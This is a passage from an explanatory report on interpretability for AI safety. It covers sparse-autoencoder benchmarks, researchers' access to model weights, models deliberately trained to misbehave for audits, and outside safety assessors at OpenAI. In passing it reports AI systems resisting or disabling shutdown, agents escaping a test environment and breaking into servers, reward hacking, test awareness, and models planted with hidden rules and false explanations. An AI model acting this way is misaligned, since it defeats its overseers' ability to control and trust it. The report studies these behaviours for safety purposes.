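| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

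Prompting the model worked far better than any SAE. Taking the difference between averages, as in the grammaticality probe, also beat SAEs on both tests with much less compute.

Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor result to the features' automatically generated labels, which tended to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts. Choosing features with the training examples instead nearly closed the gap in detection, which supports this explanation, but it did not improve steering at all. The linear probe was also excellent at detection and very poor at steering. A method that lets a developer monitor a behaviour well may therefore not let them control it.

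In February 2025, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues posted a preprint on probing, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which ICML published later that year. They tested SAE features in conditions where they should help, such as scarce data or wrong labels, and found no consistent advantage over ordinary probes. They were more candid about the research process on LessWrong. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes a pattern in which early results favoured SAEs, but the improvement disappeared once the researchers built a stronger baseline. "We really wanted SAEs to win!" they wrote. The post adds that newer SAE designs had better reconstruction scores but did not make better probes.

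In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind posted *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* on the forums. They tested whether SAEs could help detect users who ask a chatbot for something harmful. Their 4,046 training examples mixed harmful and harmless requests. Some included jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Others looked harmful but were innocent, for instance because they asked only how many words a harmful request contained. A further 3,850 examples came from different sources and used jailbreaks and disguises absent from the probes' training data.

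The team expected SAEs to do well on the unfamiliar examples because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. But an ordinary linear probe was almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar examples. A single SAE feature could not even fit the training data. About 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar examples. Retraining the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when they used the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activations, so the SAE had apparently lost relevant information.

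SAEs did help the team find and remove irrelevant formatting differences between the harmful and harmless requests, such as whether they ended in brackets. Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were still useful for exploration but were unlikely to transform interpretability, and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. They decided to give SAE research a lower priority, nine months before the team's wider change of direction. Their judgment carries some weight because Rajamanoharan had led the work on both Gated and JumpReLU SAEs.

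### Replies from defenders

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) argues that the critics had tested SAEs on the wrong kind of task. If researchers already know which concept they want, they can collect examples and train a probe. The paper says SAEs are for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for, and it lists auditing among the uses. The bracket discovery fits this argument, although Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods could detect similar flaws in data. *AuditBench* fits it less well, because its investigators did not know what each model was hiding and SAEs still made little difference.

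Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, retested SAEs on AxBench with a better procedure for choosing and labelling features, and the SAEs came close to LoRA. This supports the suspicion that SAEs are better than the original test suggested, but LoRA had scored well below prompting. The new procedure also needs labelled examples, and a main attraction of SAEs was that they didn't. Results on other steering tasks remain mixed. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a benchmark for making Llama 3.1 answer in a chosen language. Steering with the difference between averages scored 84.5 on the original activations and 42.3 on SAE features, though the two versions used different layers.

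### A challenge to the premise

All of these studies assume that a network's features are tangled and test how well SAEs untangle them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay on Goodfire's site, Nick Cammarata argues that there is little to untangle and that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition, which Cammarata had helped to produce.

That evidence included a circuit in the image model InceptionV1, in which a feature for cars appeared to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. Cammarata and Olah had taken this as a sign that the network was storing the car feature wherever it had room, for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata now says that no later neuron retrieves it, and knows of no other published example. Cammarata blames weak tools and flaws in the network's architecture for how incoherent its last layer looked. After ordinary improvements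 to the architecture, with the network's size and training data unchanged, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

Cammarata estimates that about nine in ten of the neuron responses examined in Qwen3-32B do essentially one job, though many also cover a few closely related things. About 7% do two related jobs. In 2023, the median neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata explains many apparently unrelated responses as having developed from the same original response. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

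If this is right, researchers can make sense of neurons directly, without SAEs. Independent work gives this some support. A NeurIPS 2025 paper found a transformer's own components nearly as interpretable as SAE features, and a 2026 study traced circuits through neurons alone. But Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the Qwen figures preliminary, and those figures depend on what counts as one job. Fuller evidence is to come in a companion paper.

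Goodfire had earlier taken the opposite position in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, which described SAEs as the most successful tools of their kind so far. A company that sells interpretability has a reason to announce that models are easier to understand than people thought, but in this case Goodfire also had to contradict its earlier account.

### How long each step took

Researchers applied SAEs to safety tasks fairly late. During 2024, one group used SAE features to remove bias from a classifier. That October, another tried to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, with mixed results, and in November a third strengthened a model's refusals but damaged unrelated abilities. These last two attempts came a little over a year after the Cunningham preprint and about two years after the first forum report.

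The first strong negative evidence appeared in academic preprints in January 2025, 16 months after the Cunningham preprint and eight months after Anthropic's report on Claude. More followed on the forums within two months. ICML published the probing study the same year, but the work on random models did not appear at ICLR until 2026, under a new title. If Cammarata is right about superposition, the method's premise took the longest to correct. Distill published the car circuit in 2020, and one of its discoverers publicly withdrew the interpretation six years later.

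Conference output did not slow down after the negative results. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite five ICLR papers from 2025 and 14 from 2026, along with three long ACL papers from 2025 and 14 from 2026. Researchers submitted the 2026 papers after Google DeepMind's post. Both conferences also grew over the same period, but by less than 50%.

The survey also sorts its 138 studies by main subject:

| Main subject | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 12 October |
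|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE designs and general methods | 1 | 9 | 25 | 26 |
| Safety and alignment | 0 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Everything else, such as retrieval or speech | 0 | 7 | 22 | 31 |

Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against reading these figures as a growth curve, because they selected the studies and count a 2024 preprint under 2025 if a conference published it then. The proportions are still informative. Studies of the method itself make up 44% of the total and safety studies 12%. The share of studies on designs and methods has fallen since 2024, as researchers have found more applications, while the share on safety has barely changed.

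### Which routes the history supports

Feasibility explains the most. Free models and ready-made SAEs made the method popular and also made it easy to criticise. A student could train an SAE on a small open-weight model in an hour, and from 2024 could download trained ones for Gemma 2. Wu and colleagues say they preferred models for which trained SAEs already existed, and Google DeepMind's test also used Gemma 2.

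There is little sign that reviewers filtered out negative findings. ICML and ICLR accepted at least three papers that cast doubt on SAEs or on the usual ways of scoring them. Rejected papers could change this conclusion, but nobody has counted them.

One team took its polished results to a conference and its looser ones to the forums. Smith and colleagues posted their results on the forums because they did not think them a good fit for a paper. *Activation Steering with SAEs*, an earlier post by Conmy and Nanda from the same group, reported success in steering towards anger and a less clear result with weddings, and came with a note that the work "didn't meet our bar for a full paper". Rajamanoharan and Nanda also co-wrote the negative study at ICML, so the team addressed the question in both places.

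The evidence for anticipation is weaker. The probing study reports that its researchers were discouraged at first and only "eventually" realised that a rigorous negative result was worth publishing. Others may have given up at that point. The many papers on new designs also fit the theory that researchers work on whatever is easy to score, and Smith and colleagues urged the field to put much less effort into improving reconstruction scores. But researchers who sincerely believed that better reconstruction would lead to better audits would have written the same papers.

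SAEs are also unusual because they became famous, which gave critics a reason to test them and conferences a reason to publish the criticism. A method that only a few groups use might have the same faults for years without anyone running the comparison. We also can't tell from this history what the people who designed new SAEs would otherwise have studied. Linear probes would make a useful contrast, since they came from academic research and did best in Google DeepMind's test, but received much less attention from the safety community while SAEs were popular.

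## Access to model weights

Researchers' access to a model limits a project before any reviewer sees it. That access ranges from reading a chatbot's replies to having everything the developer used to build it. Researchers could test sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on models with publicly available weights, but nobody outside Anthropic could run the same tests on Claude.

### What each level of access permits

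*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts possible access for outside evaluators into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators see only what a model writes, sometimes including its reasoning. Grey-box access adds some of the numbers behind the text, such as the probability of each token, and may let evaluators fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data). With white-box access, they can also change activations and calculate gradients, which show how much a small change to each number in the model would alter the output. Evaluators can submit these experiments through an interface, so the weights need not leave the developer's servers.

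Few developers also release their training data or checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The table extends the scheme to cover both and adds the methods and safety questions that go with each kind of access.

| What researchers can use | Interpretability methods | Example of a safety question |
|---|---|---|
| Text outputs | Varied prompts; reading the model's written reasoning | Does the model misbehave in the situations that researchers try? |
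| Token probabilities | Comparing how likely the model finds two sentences | How likely is a harmful reply that rarely appears? |
| Fine-tuning through the developer's service | Comparing behaviour before and after | Does the model have a dangerous ability that it normally doesn't show? |
| Activations, to read only | Probes, SAEs | Does the model recognise a test without saying so? |
| Weights, or permission to change activations | Steering, circuits, gradients | Does recognising the test cause the good behaviour? |
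| Checkpoints | Tracking when a mechanism forms | When in training did a harmful behaviour begin? |
| Training data and recipes | Tracing a behaviour to examples and retraining without them | Which examples taught the behaviour, and would removing them help? |

Access that lets researchers change activations, as well as read them, is especially important. An outsider who could only read activations might have found a direction for test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Anthropic had to subtract that direction to show that the model's perfect test score depended on it.

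Outside evaluators often get only black-box access. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues believe that black-box access matches the Code's "best practice", grey-box access its "state of the art", and white-box access its "more innovative" processes. If they are right, a company could follow best practice without letting outsiders study the model's internals.

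### Why research gathers around a few models

Researchers without access to closed models choose among freely available ones, and each family suits different work. Results on GPT-2 small can be compared with many earlier circuit studies. Pythia comes in many sizes, with checkpoints and public training data. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) used five Pythia models because it was possible to count how often each token had appeared in their training text. Olmo, from the nonprofit Ai2, comes with even more of its training materials.

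Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) provides free SAEs for every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. To make these tools, the company stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total, which few universities could afford. The release therefore lowers the cost of SAE research for others, although the company's interpretability team had already made such research a lower priority. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team says it hopes the tools will still be useful. The ARENA training programme also planned to move its teaching material to the new tools, so many beginners will learn interpretability on Gemma.

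Other choices follow the same pattern. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) covers seven models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and uses SAEs that others had already released for each. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAE features, lists several releases for GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B. Chinese developers have begun to offer SAEs too. Alibaba Cloud has announced Qwen-Scope, a set of SAEs for the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, which it promotes for both understanding and improving models.

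When many groups study the same model, they can check each other's results. They may also mistake that model's peculiarities for facts about language models in general.

Existing counts of the models that researchers study cover only parts of the field. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) took 184 papers from a survey of interpretability research and recorded the largest open-weight model in each. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Some of the scores are estimates, and the count is more than two years old. The other count is the review of syntax research by Graichen and colleagues, in which BERT dominated. Most of the 140 mechanistic papers in that review examined fully trained models, though a fair number tracked how models develop during training.

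Researchers' preference for weak models continued after much better open-weight models came out, so closed weights cannot fully explain it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that the difficulty of running large models is partly to blame. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras, 2026) found a similar delay in research that does not need weights. Across 12,668 papers that tested language models in applied fields, the median paper's models scored 10.45 points below the best public model at the time of testing on an index of AI capability, so slow publication does not explain the gap. Even if every developer released its weights, many researchers would probably keep studying older models.

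### Whether findings in small models hold in larger ones

This would matter less if large models used the same mechanisms as small ones. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field has no clear principles for predicting when they do. Models differ in their design, their training data and the random numbers that fill their weights before training starts. It is not even obvious what "the same circuit" means, since the order of the attention heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott proposes five ways in which parts of two models might correspond:

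| Kind of correspondence | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Functional | Do the parts do the same job? |
| Positional | Are they at a similar depth in the model? |
| Developmental | Do they form at a similar point in training? |
| Relational | Do they work with other parts in a similar way? |
| Configurational | Do they have a similar geometry in the weights or activations? |

Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, correspond in the first four ways across many models. To test the idea on something simpler, Trott looked for heads that attend to the token just before the current one. Each head's score for a sentence of *n* tokens is

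R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(*n*, *n* − 1)] / (*n* − 1)

where A(3, 2), for example, is the share of its attention that the head gives to token 2 when processing token 3. In a four-token sentence with shares of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, the head scores 0.8.

Trott used a laptop to run this test on four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each size had nine versions that started from different random numbers, and Trott examined each version at 16 points in training. Strong previous-token heads consistently emerged after about 1,000 training steps, but their position varied much more than their timing. In the smallest model, they appeared in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others. The heads emerged slightly earlier and became stronger in larger models.

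Someone monitoring a particular head for safety might therefore have to find it again whenever a developer retrained the model, even with the same design and data. Trott's test of generalisation was also an easy one, because all the models came from one family and the largest was tiny by current standards. Trott measured where the heads attend, but not whether their output affects the model's predictions. Testing more of the available models would only partly solve the problem. Developers build them for their own research or commercial purposes, so they are not a representative sample of possible models.

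A replication that moved beyond Pythia had less success. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) repeated a study of how models resolve conflicts between a recalled fact and a false statement in the prompt. For example, given "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", a model can recall "Apple" or copy "Google". The original researchers had found that a few specialised attention heads largely determined which answer the model gave.

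The main findings held in GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B. In GPT-2 small, Dotsinski and colleagues raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46% by multiplying two heads' attention to the false answer by five, which suppresses copying. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found only one head that strongly favoured the false answer. Turning it off, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the truth, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. The mechanism may be spread over more heads in Llama, or the logit lens, which the researchers used to find the heads, may have missed the important ones.

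Size alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since Llama 3.1 8B is only slightly larger than Pythia 6.9B. Even within GPT-2 small, the finding depended on the prompts. Many of them concerned products such as the "Nintendo DS Lite", whose names contain the correct answer, and the intervention worked much less well on most other subjects. When the researchers replaced the repeated sentence with a question, GPT-2 small gave the true answer in about half of cases without any intervention. A study could therefore test several models and still mislead if all its prompts share a flaw.

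Some findings do hold across models. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests whether automatic labels on SAE features still fit when a text changes language, script or wording. Its main results for Gemma 3 27B also held for two smaller Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports consistent results in models from 25 million to 8 billion weights and suggests that they will hold in frontier models, whose internals the researchers could not inspect. Agreement across that range is some evidence for this, but the Llama replication shows why someone should still test the larger models.

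### Sharing large models

Just loading a model with 530 billion weights takes about a terabyte of graphics memory, spread over many machines. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers study large open-weight models without hosting them. A researcher writes an experiment in NNsight, a free programming tool, which converts the experiment into a list of activations to read or change and calculations to perform. NDIF runs the experiment on an already loaded copy of the model, which many people can share, and returns the results the researcher asked to save. In one example, a few lines of code activate three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, and the model produces "lie" instead of "truth".

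In the earlier formula for a project's expected reward, this lowers the cost *c* and raises the chance *f* of finishing. For a closed model, it does not change *a*, the chance of getting access. A company could offer outsiders a similar service for its own models without handing over the weights. But the company would have to agree, and it might be able to see what the outsiders were looking for.

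### Training models to misbehave

Researchers can also take a small open model and train it to behave badly, as Sheshadri and colleagues did for *AuditBench*. For *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. They chose this model partly because SAEs and circuit-tracing tools already existed for it. In one scenario, the model is given ten facts about its situation and decides whether to violate a safety policy. The hidden rule might depend on whether oversight is weak, logging is off and the estimated risk is high.

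Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned no explanation, and others learned to give a false one. An AI investigator saw ten decisions by a model, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict other decisions. The purpose was to find out whether a tool reveals anything that an investigator could not learn by asking. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a tool can improve the best possible accuracy:

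improvement ≤ √(*I* / 2)

Here *I* is the information that the tool adds about the model's answer, beyond what the ten examples, the model's explanation and the new case provide. If the explanation already reveals the rule, *I* is zero and no tool can help.

When the explanations were true, asking the model worked at least as well as any white-box method. When they were false or missing, methods based on gradients raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. The models were small and their rules were simple and artificial, so the ranking could change for a large model with a goal that nobody planted. But Zhong and colleagues argue that methods that struggle under these favourable conditions are unlikely to succeed in a real audit.

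### Tracing behaviour through open training data

Someone who finds a harmful mechanism in a finished model may still not know what caused it. Ai2 publishes Olmo's training data, checkpoints, recipes and evaluation tools, and in September 2026 it described how Goodfire had used them. Goodfire studied preference training, in which developers train a model to favour the better of two replies. Leon Bergen, one of the researchers, said they could change one part of the process and compare the result with Ai2's official checkpoints. With only the finished model, they would have had to guess which part was responsible.

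Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) describes a method for predicting which behaviours training on preference data will strengthen or weaken. Before training, the researchers pass the data through a model and record which concepts the model computes for each example. Their predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what the models later learned (R² = 0.9). Goodfire used Ai2's Dolci dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs and also tested Llama models with up to 70 billion weights.

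Training on this data improved general performance but made models more likely to answer harmful requests. Goodfire traced part of the problem to pairs in which the preferred reply complied with a dangerous request framed as fiction and the rejected reply refused. Correcting for such pairs preserved the performance gain and avoided the loss of safety. The method also found changes that nobody would have thought to test for, including a new preference for stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

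Goodfire could only partly stop models from inventing web links and from flattering users who asked nonsensical physics questions. To check the method, the researchers added mentions of goblins to some of the training replies, and the trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its responses. The method found the cause and stopped the behavior. Goodfire sells these techniques as part of Silico, so it has an interest in showing that they work, but anyone can examine the data it used.

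In related work on an earlier Olmo model, Goodfire used a probe to find training pairs that made the model comply with harmful requests. Removing them reduced the behaviour by 63%, and swapping the preferred and rejected replies reduced it by 78%. The second result suggests that many of the pairs were mislabelled.

Access to a model's training data does not always let researchers fix its behavior. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Rosser and Lee describe trying to remove several habits from Olmo 3, such as giving politically liberal answers and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each habit, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that seemed most responsible and retrained the model. This generally worked no better than removing examples at random. Even deleting all the bold formatting from the data did not make the model use less of it. They suspect that the model had already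 acquired most of these habits in an earlier stage of training.

Refusing harmful requests was the one behaviour Rosser and Lee could clearly change, and it is also the one Goodfire traced most successfully. Rosser and Lee used a small, simplified version of a different training stage, so the studies do not contradict each other. Their methods had also worked well on a planted problem. A model trained on a mix of risky financial advice and harmless examples gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time, and the rate fell to zero after they removed the examples a language model had flagged. The same methods mostly failed on habits that nobody had planted, which is a reason for caution about results from models that researchers have trained to misbehave.

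### How much closed models put out of reach

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say the two main obstacles to research on large-scale AI are secrecy about commercial models' weights and a lack of computing power. Better open-weight models have made the secrecy less of an obstacle. Goodfire's work on Kimi K3 and two other Chinese models shows that outsiders no longer need Claude's weights to study reward hacking in a capable model.

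Open-weight models still require computing power, and many come without their training data. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and fine-tuning the largest ones takes substantial resources and expertise, and that most "open source" frontier models are only open-weight. A university group may therefore be able to find a cheating direction in a Chinese model but not the training examples that produced it. To look for such examples, it would have to use Olmo or a similar model with public training data, and hope that the same cause applies.

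Open models are also a poor substitute when researchers want to understand a particular closed model. Google DeepMind's researchers, for example, could not properly investigate why OpenAI's Codex models resisted shutdown. An explanation found in Kimi, an open model, might not apply to Codex, because two models can behave alike for different reasons. Closed weights are therefore a moderate obstacle to testing an interpretability method on a safety problem, and a much greater one to using it to help decide whether a closed model is safe to release.

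### The security case against wider access

Tse and colleagues explain that once developers publish a model's weights, they cannot recall them, monitor their use or make users install a correction. Others can remove the safeguards through further training and share the result, and even fine-tuning for harmless purposes can accidentally weaken them. The framework therefore recommends more cautious limits before an open release than before a closed one. Z.AI, one of its two publishers, develops open-weight models, so it has little reason to exaggerate these risks. The framework also lists interpretability research and outside scrutiny as benefits of openness.

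These objections are weaker when a company gives access only to selected evaluators, but Charnock and colleagues describe the risks that remain. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and access to activations and gradients could help someone reconstruct parts of the weights. An evaluator might leak weaknesses in the safeguards, misuse a version of the model that has no safeguards, or carry knowledge from one company to a competitor. Staff must also spend time supervising the work.

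Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks. Evaluators could work on the developer's servers or premises, with temporary accounts and access only to what they need. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for deep but secure access. They accept that many details should stay confidential, so they want independent auditors to examine what the public cannot. Companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the two most demanding of their four audit levels are not yet feasible, including the highest, at which auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

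Evaluators also need time. Under the EU's Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but two outside groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. In a few days, evaluators can usually do little more than run existing tests. Finding a new mechanism and checking that it causes a behaviour would take longer, even with full access to the weights. Invited evaluators may also have to accept limits on what they publish.

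## What researchers may not publish, or choose not to

Researchers who study a model's internals cannot always publish what they find. Companies may withhold findings because a rival could copy a training method, or because an attacker could exploit a weak safeguard before the developer fixes it. Some researchers, both inside and outside companies, also fear that explaining how models work would help others build dangerous AI sooner.

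How long a finding should stay unpublished depends partly on why it was withheld. A developer can usually let researchers describe a security flaw after fixing it, while a trade secret may stay valuable for years. If a finding would speed up the development of dangerous AI, there may be a case for withholding it until someone knows how to control such AI, whether the finding comes from a company or a student posting on a forum. These reasons also overlap, so readers who see a redacted paragraph often can't tell which one applied.

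### Release rules at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported in *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race* that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules for publishing research. Seven current and former scientists described tougher vetting of papers, and "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months before publication. Former researchers said the company was most reluctant to release innovations that competitors could use, or results that made its Gemini models look worse than their rivals. A person close to the company said the changes would help researchers frustrated at spending time on papers the company would not approve.

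That defence in effect describes researchers anticipating the rules, since those who know what the company will block can choose other questions. Still, the rules did not stop every unwelcome result. The company's interpretability team posted its negative findings on sparse autoencoders in March 2025, and in December the team described how Gemini had disabled a shutdown script. Neither is a hard test of the rules, because sparse autoencoders are not a product and the team had a reassuring explanation for Gemini's behaviour.

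### What OpenAI's assessors may see and publish

Companies can apply similar rules to outsiders by contract. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. Testers could publish non-commercial research only with OpenAI's prior written approval. The agreements treated outputs as confidential if they came from a model, or a version of a public model, that was still unreleased on the planned publication date. A tester who found dangerous behavior in an early version might therefore be unable to publish the evidence, even after OpenAI had released a corrected version. One excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, which have no fixed limit.

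OpenAI changed its approach after July 2026, when its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. In September, Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with employee-level access, and Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the principles OpenAI published later that month. Under these principles, assessors should be able to reach their own conclusions, but companies get time to fix problems before publication and can request redactions. The delay is mainly for security, while redactions can also protect commercial interests.

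On 16 November, OpenAI named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are Apollo Research, which studies scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers; METR, a nonprofit that had already investigated the Hugging Face attack; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire. Assessors can publish their findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

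| Assessor | What it examines | What it expects to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports, with their limitations |
| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Lessons and findings as the work progresses |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), with a test of its monitors to follow | Findings, under the programme's general rule |
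| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | One report, covering released models only |

Goodfire's assignment is the closest to interpretability research. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to make safety improvements. OpenAI could therefore use the work while the public has little to check. Mowshowitz welcomes the extra help with interpretability but thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

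Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that.

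*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the assessor Transluce, gives the fullest account of the terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff approved by OpenAI can use a handful of models, including at least one internal model, and read their raw reasoning. They can also review transcripts from earlier training and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its activities are safe. Transluce can request more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. OpenAI pays for computing but not for Transluce's work.

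Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish any results on internal-only models. Its announcement gives no end date for that restriction and no time limit for OpenAI's advance review. An unredacted version will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which can also hear disputes about redactions. The committee can therefore compare the unredacted and public versions, although it is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

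### Whether the access matches the pledge

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow, that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal chat. Even Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance.

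OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz argues that people should be glad the programme exists, since OpenAI created it voluntarily, but should also say that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

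Apollo had set a high standard for such work before it signed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or their findings have little influence on decisions. By 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), and Nightingale's researchers doubted it could reach a definitive finding.

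If they are right, the limits on access will matter more than the redactions. Readers of a redacted report at least know that evidence exists, but an assessor who never sees the relevant training run has no evidence from it to report or redact.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can also tell outsiders what they know, but they risk their jobs. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact.

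OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information and broken clear policies. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not describe specific violations or link the dismissals to METR. In a later statement, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

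The three researchers disagree. Korbak said the reason OpenAI gave, only verbally, was how Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was access to an executive's email, and that the company had granted this access for recruiting and then failed to remove it when asked. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' joint letter says Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The three also deny leaking concerns to The Information about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model.

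Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers are describing their own conduct. The dismissals could discourage disclosure whoever is right. Employees who don't know what they may disclose have reason to say less than the rules allow, and the three wrote that colleagues were already afraid to speak. The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to narrow auditors' access. OpenAI kept working with METR and included it in the November programme, so the first fear has not come true. Korbak sees the programme's limits as a quiet retreat from Altman's pledge.

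### Whether to publish interpretability research at all

Some researchers who don't have to satisfy an employer also wonder whether to publish. Marius Hobbhahn, now chief executive of Apollo Research, and Lawrence Chan discussed this in an April 2023 forum post, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* They asked whether findings in the field might improve models' capabilities faster than their safety, since people who understand a network can often see ways to improve it.

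Fu, Dao and colleagues had given an example a few months earlier in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022). They wanted an alternative to the transformer that would handle long texts with less computation. To find out what existing alternatives lacked, they tested them on small artificial tasks, including one based on induction heads, the pattern-copying mechanism that interpretability researchers had discovered. The existing alternatives did badly, so the team built a new component that could do these tasks. With it, their model came close to a transformer on ordinary text.

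Hobbhahn and Chan also gave reasons to publish. Making AI safe is probably hard enough to require many people who can build on one another's work. Newcomers and people with few contacts cannot read documents that circulate privately, and publications help researchers and organisations earn credibility. Hobbhahn and Chan found no general answer to whether a result should be published. They recommended comparing how much it would help safety with how much it would help capabilities. They advised publishing low-risk work widely, and first showing work that could greatly advance capabilities to a few trusted people and organisations.

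Others wanted more caution or were less worried. Earlier the same month, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had supported interpretability in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, but urged researchers to keep their work closed if it began to advance the frontier of capabilities. Segerie later included the risk of advancing capabilities among the reasons to doubt interpretability as a whole, but one commenter thought this objection was too sweeping.

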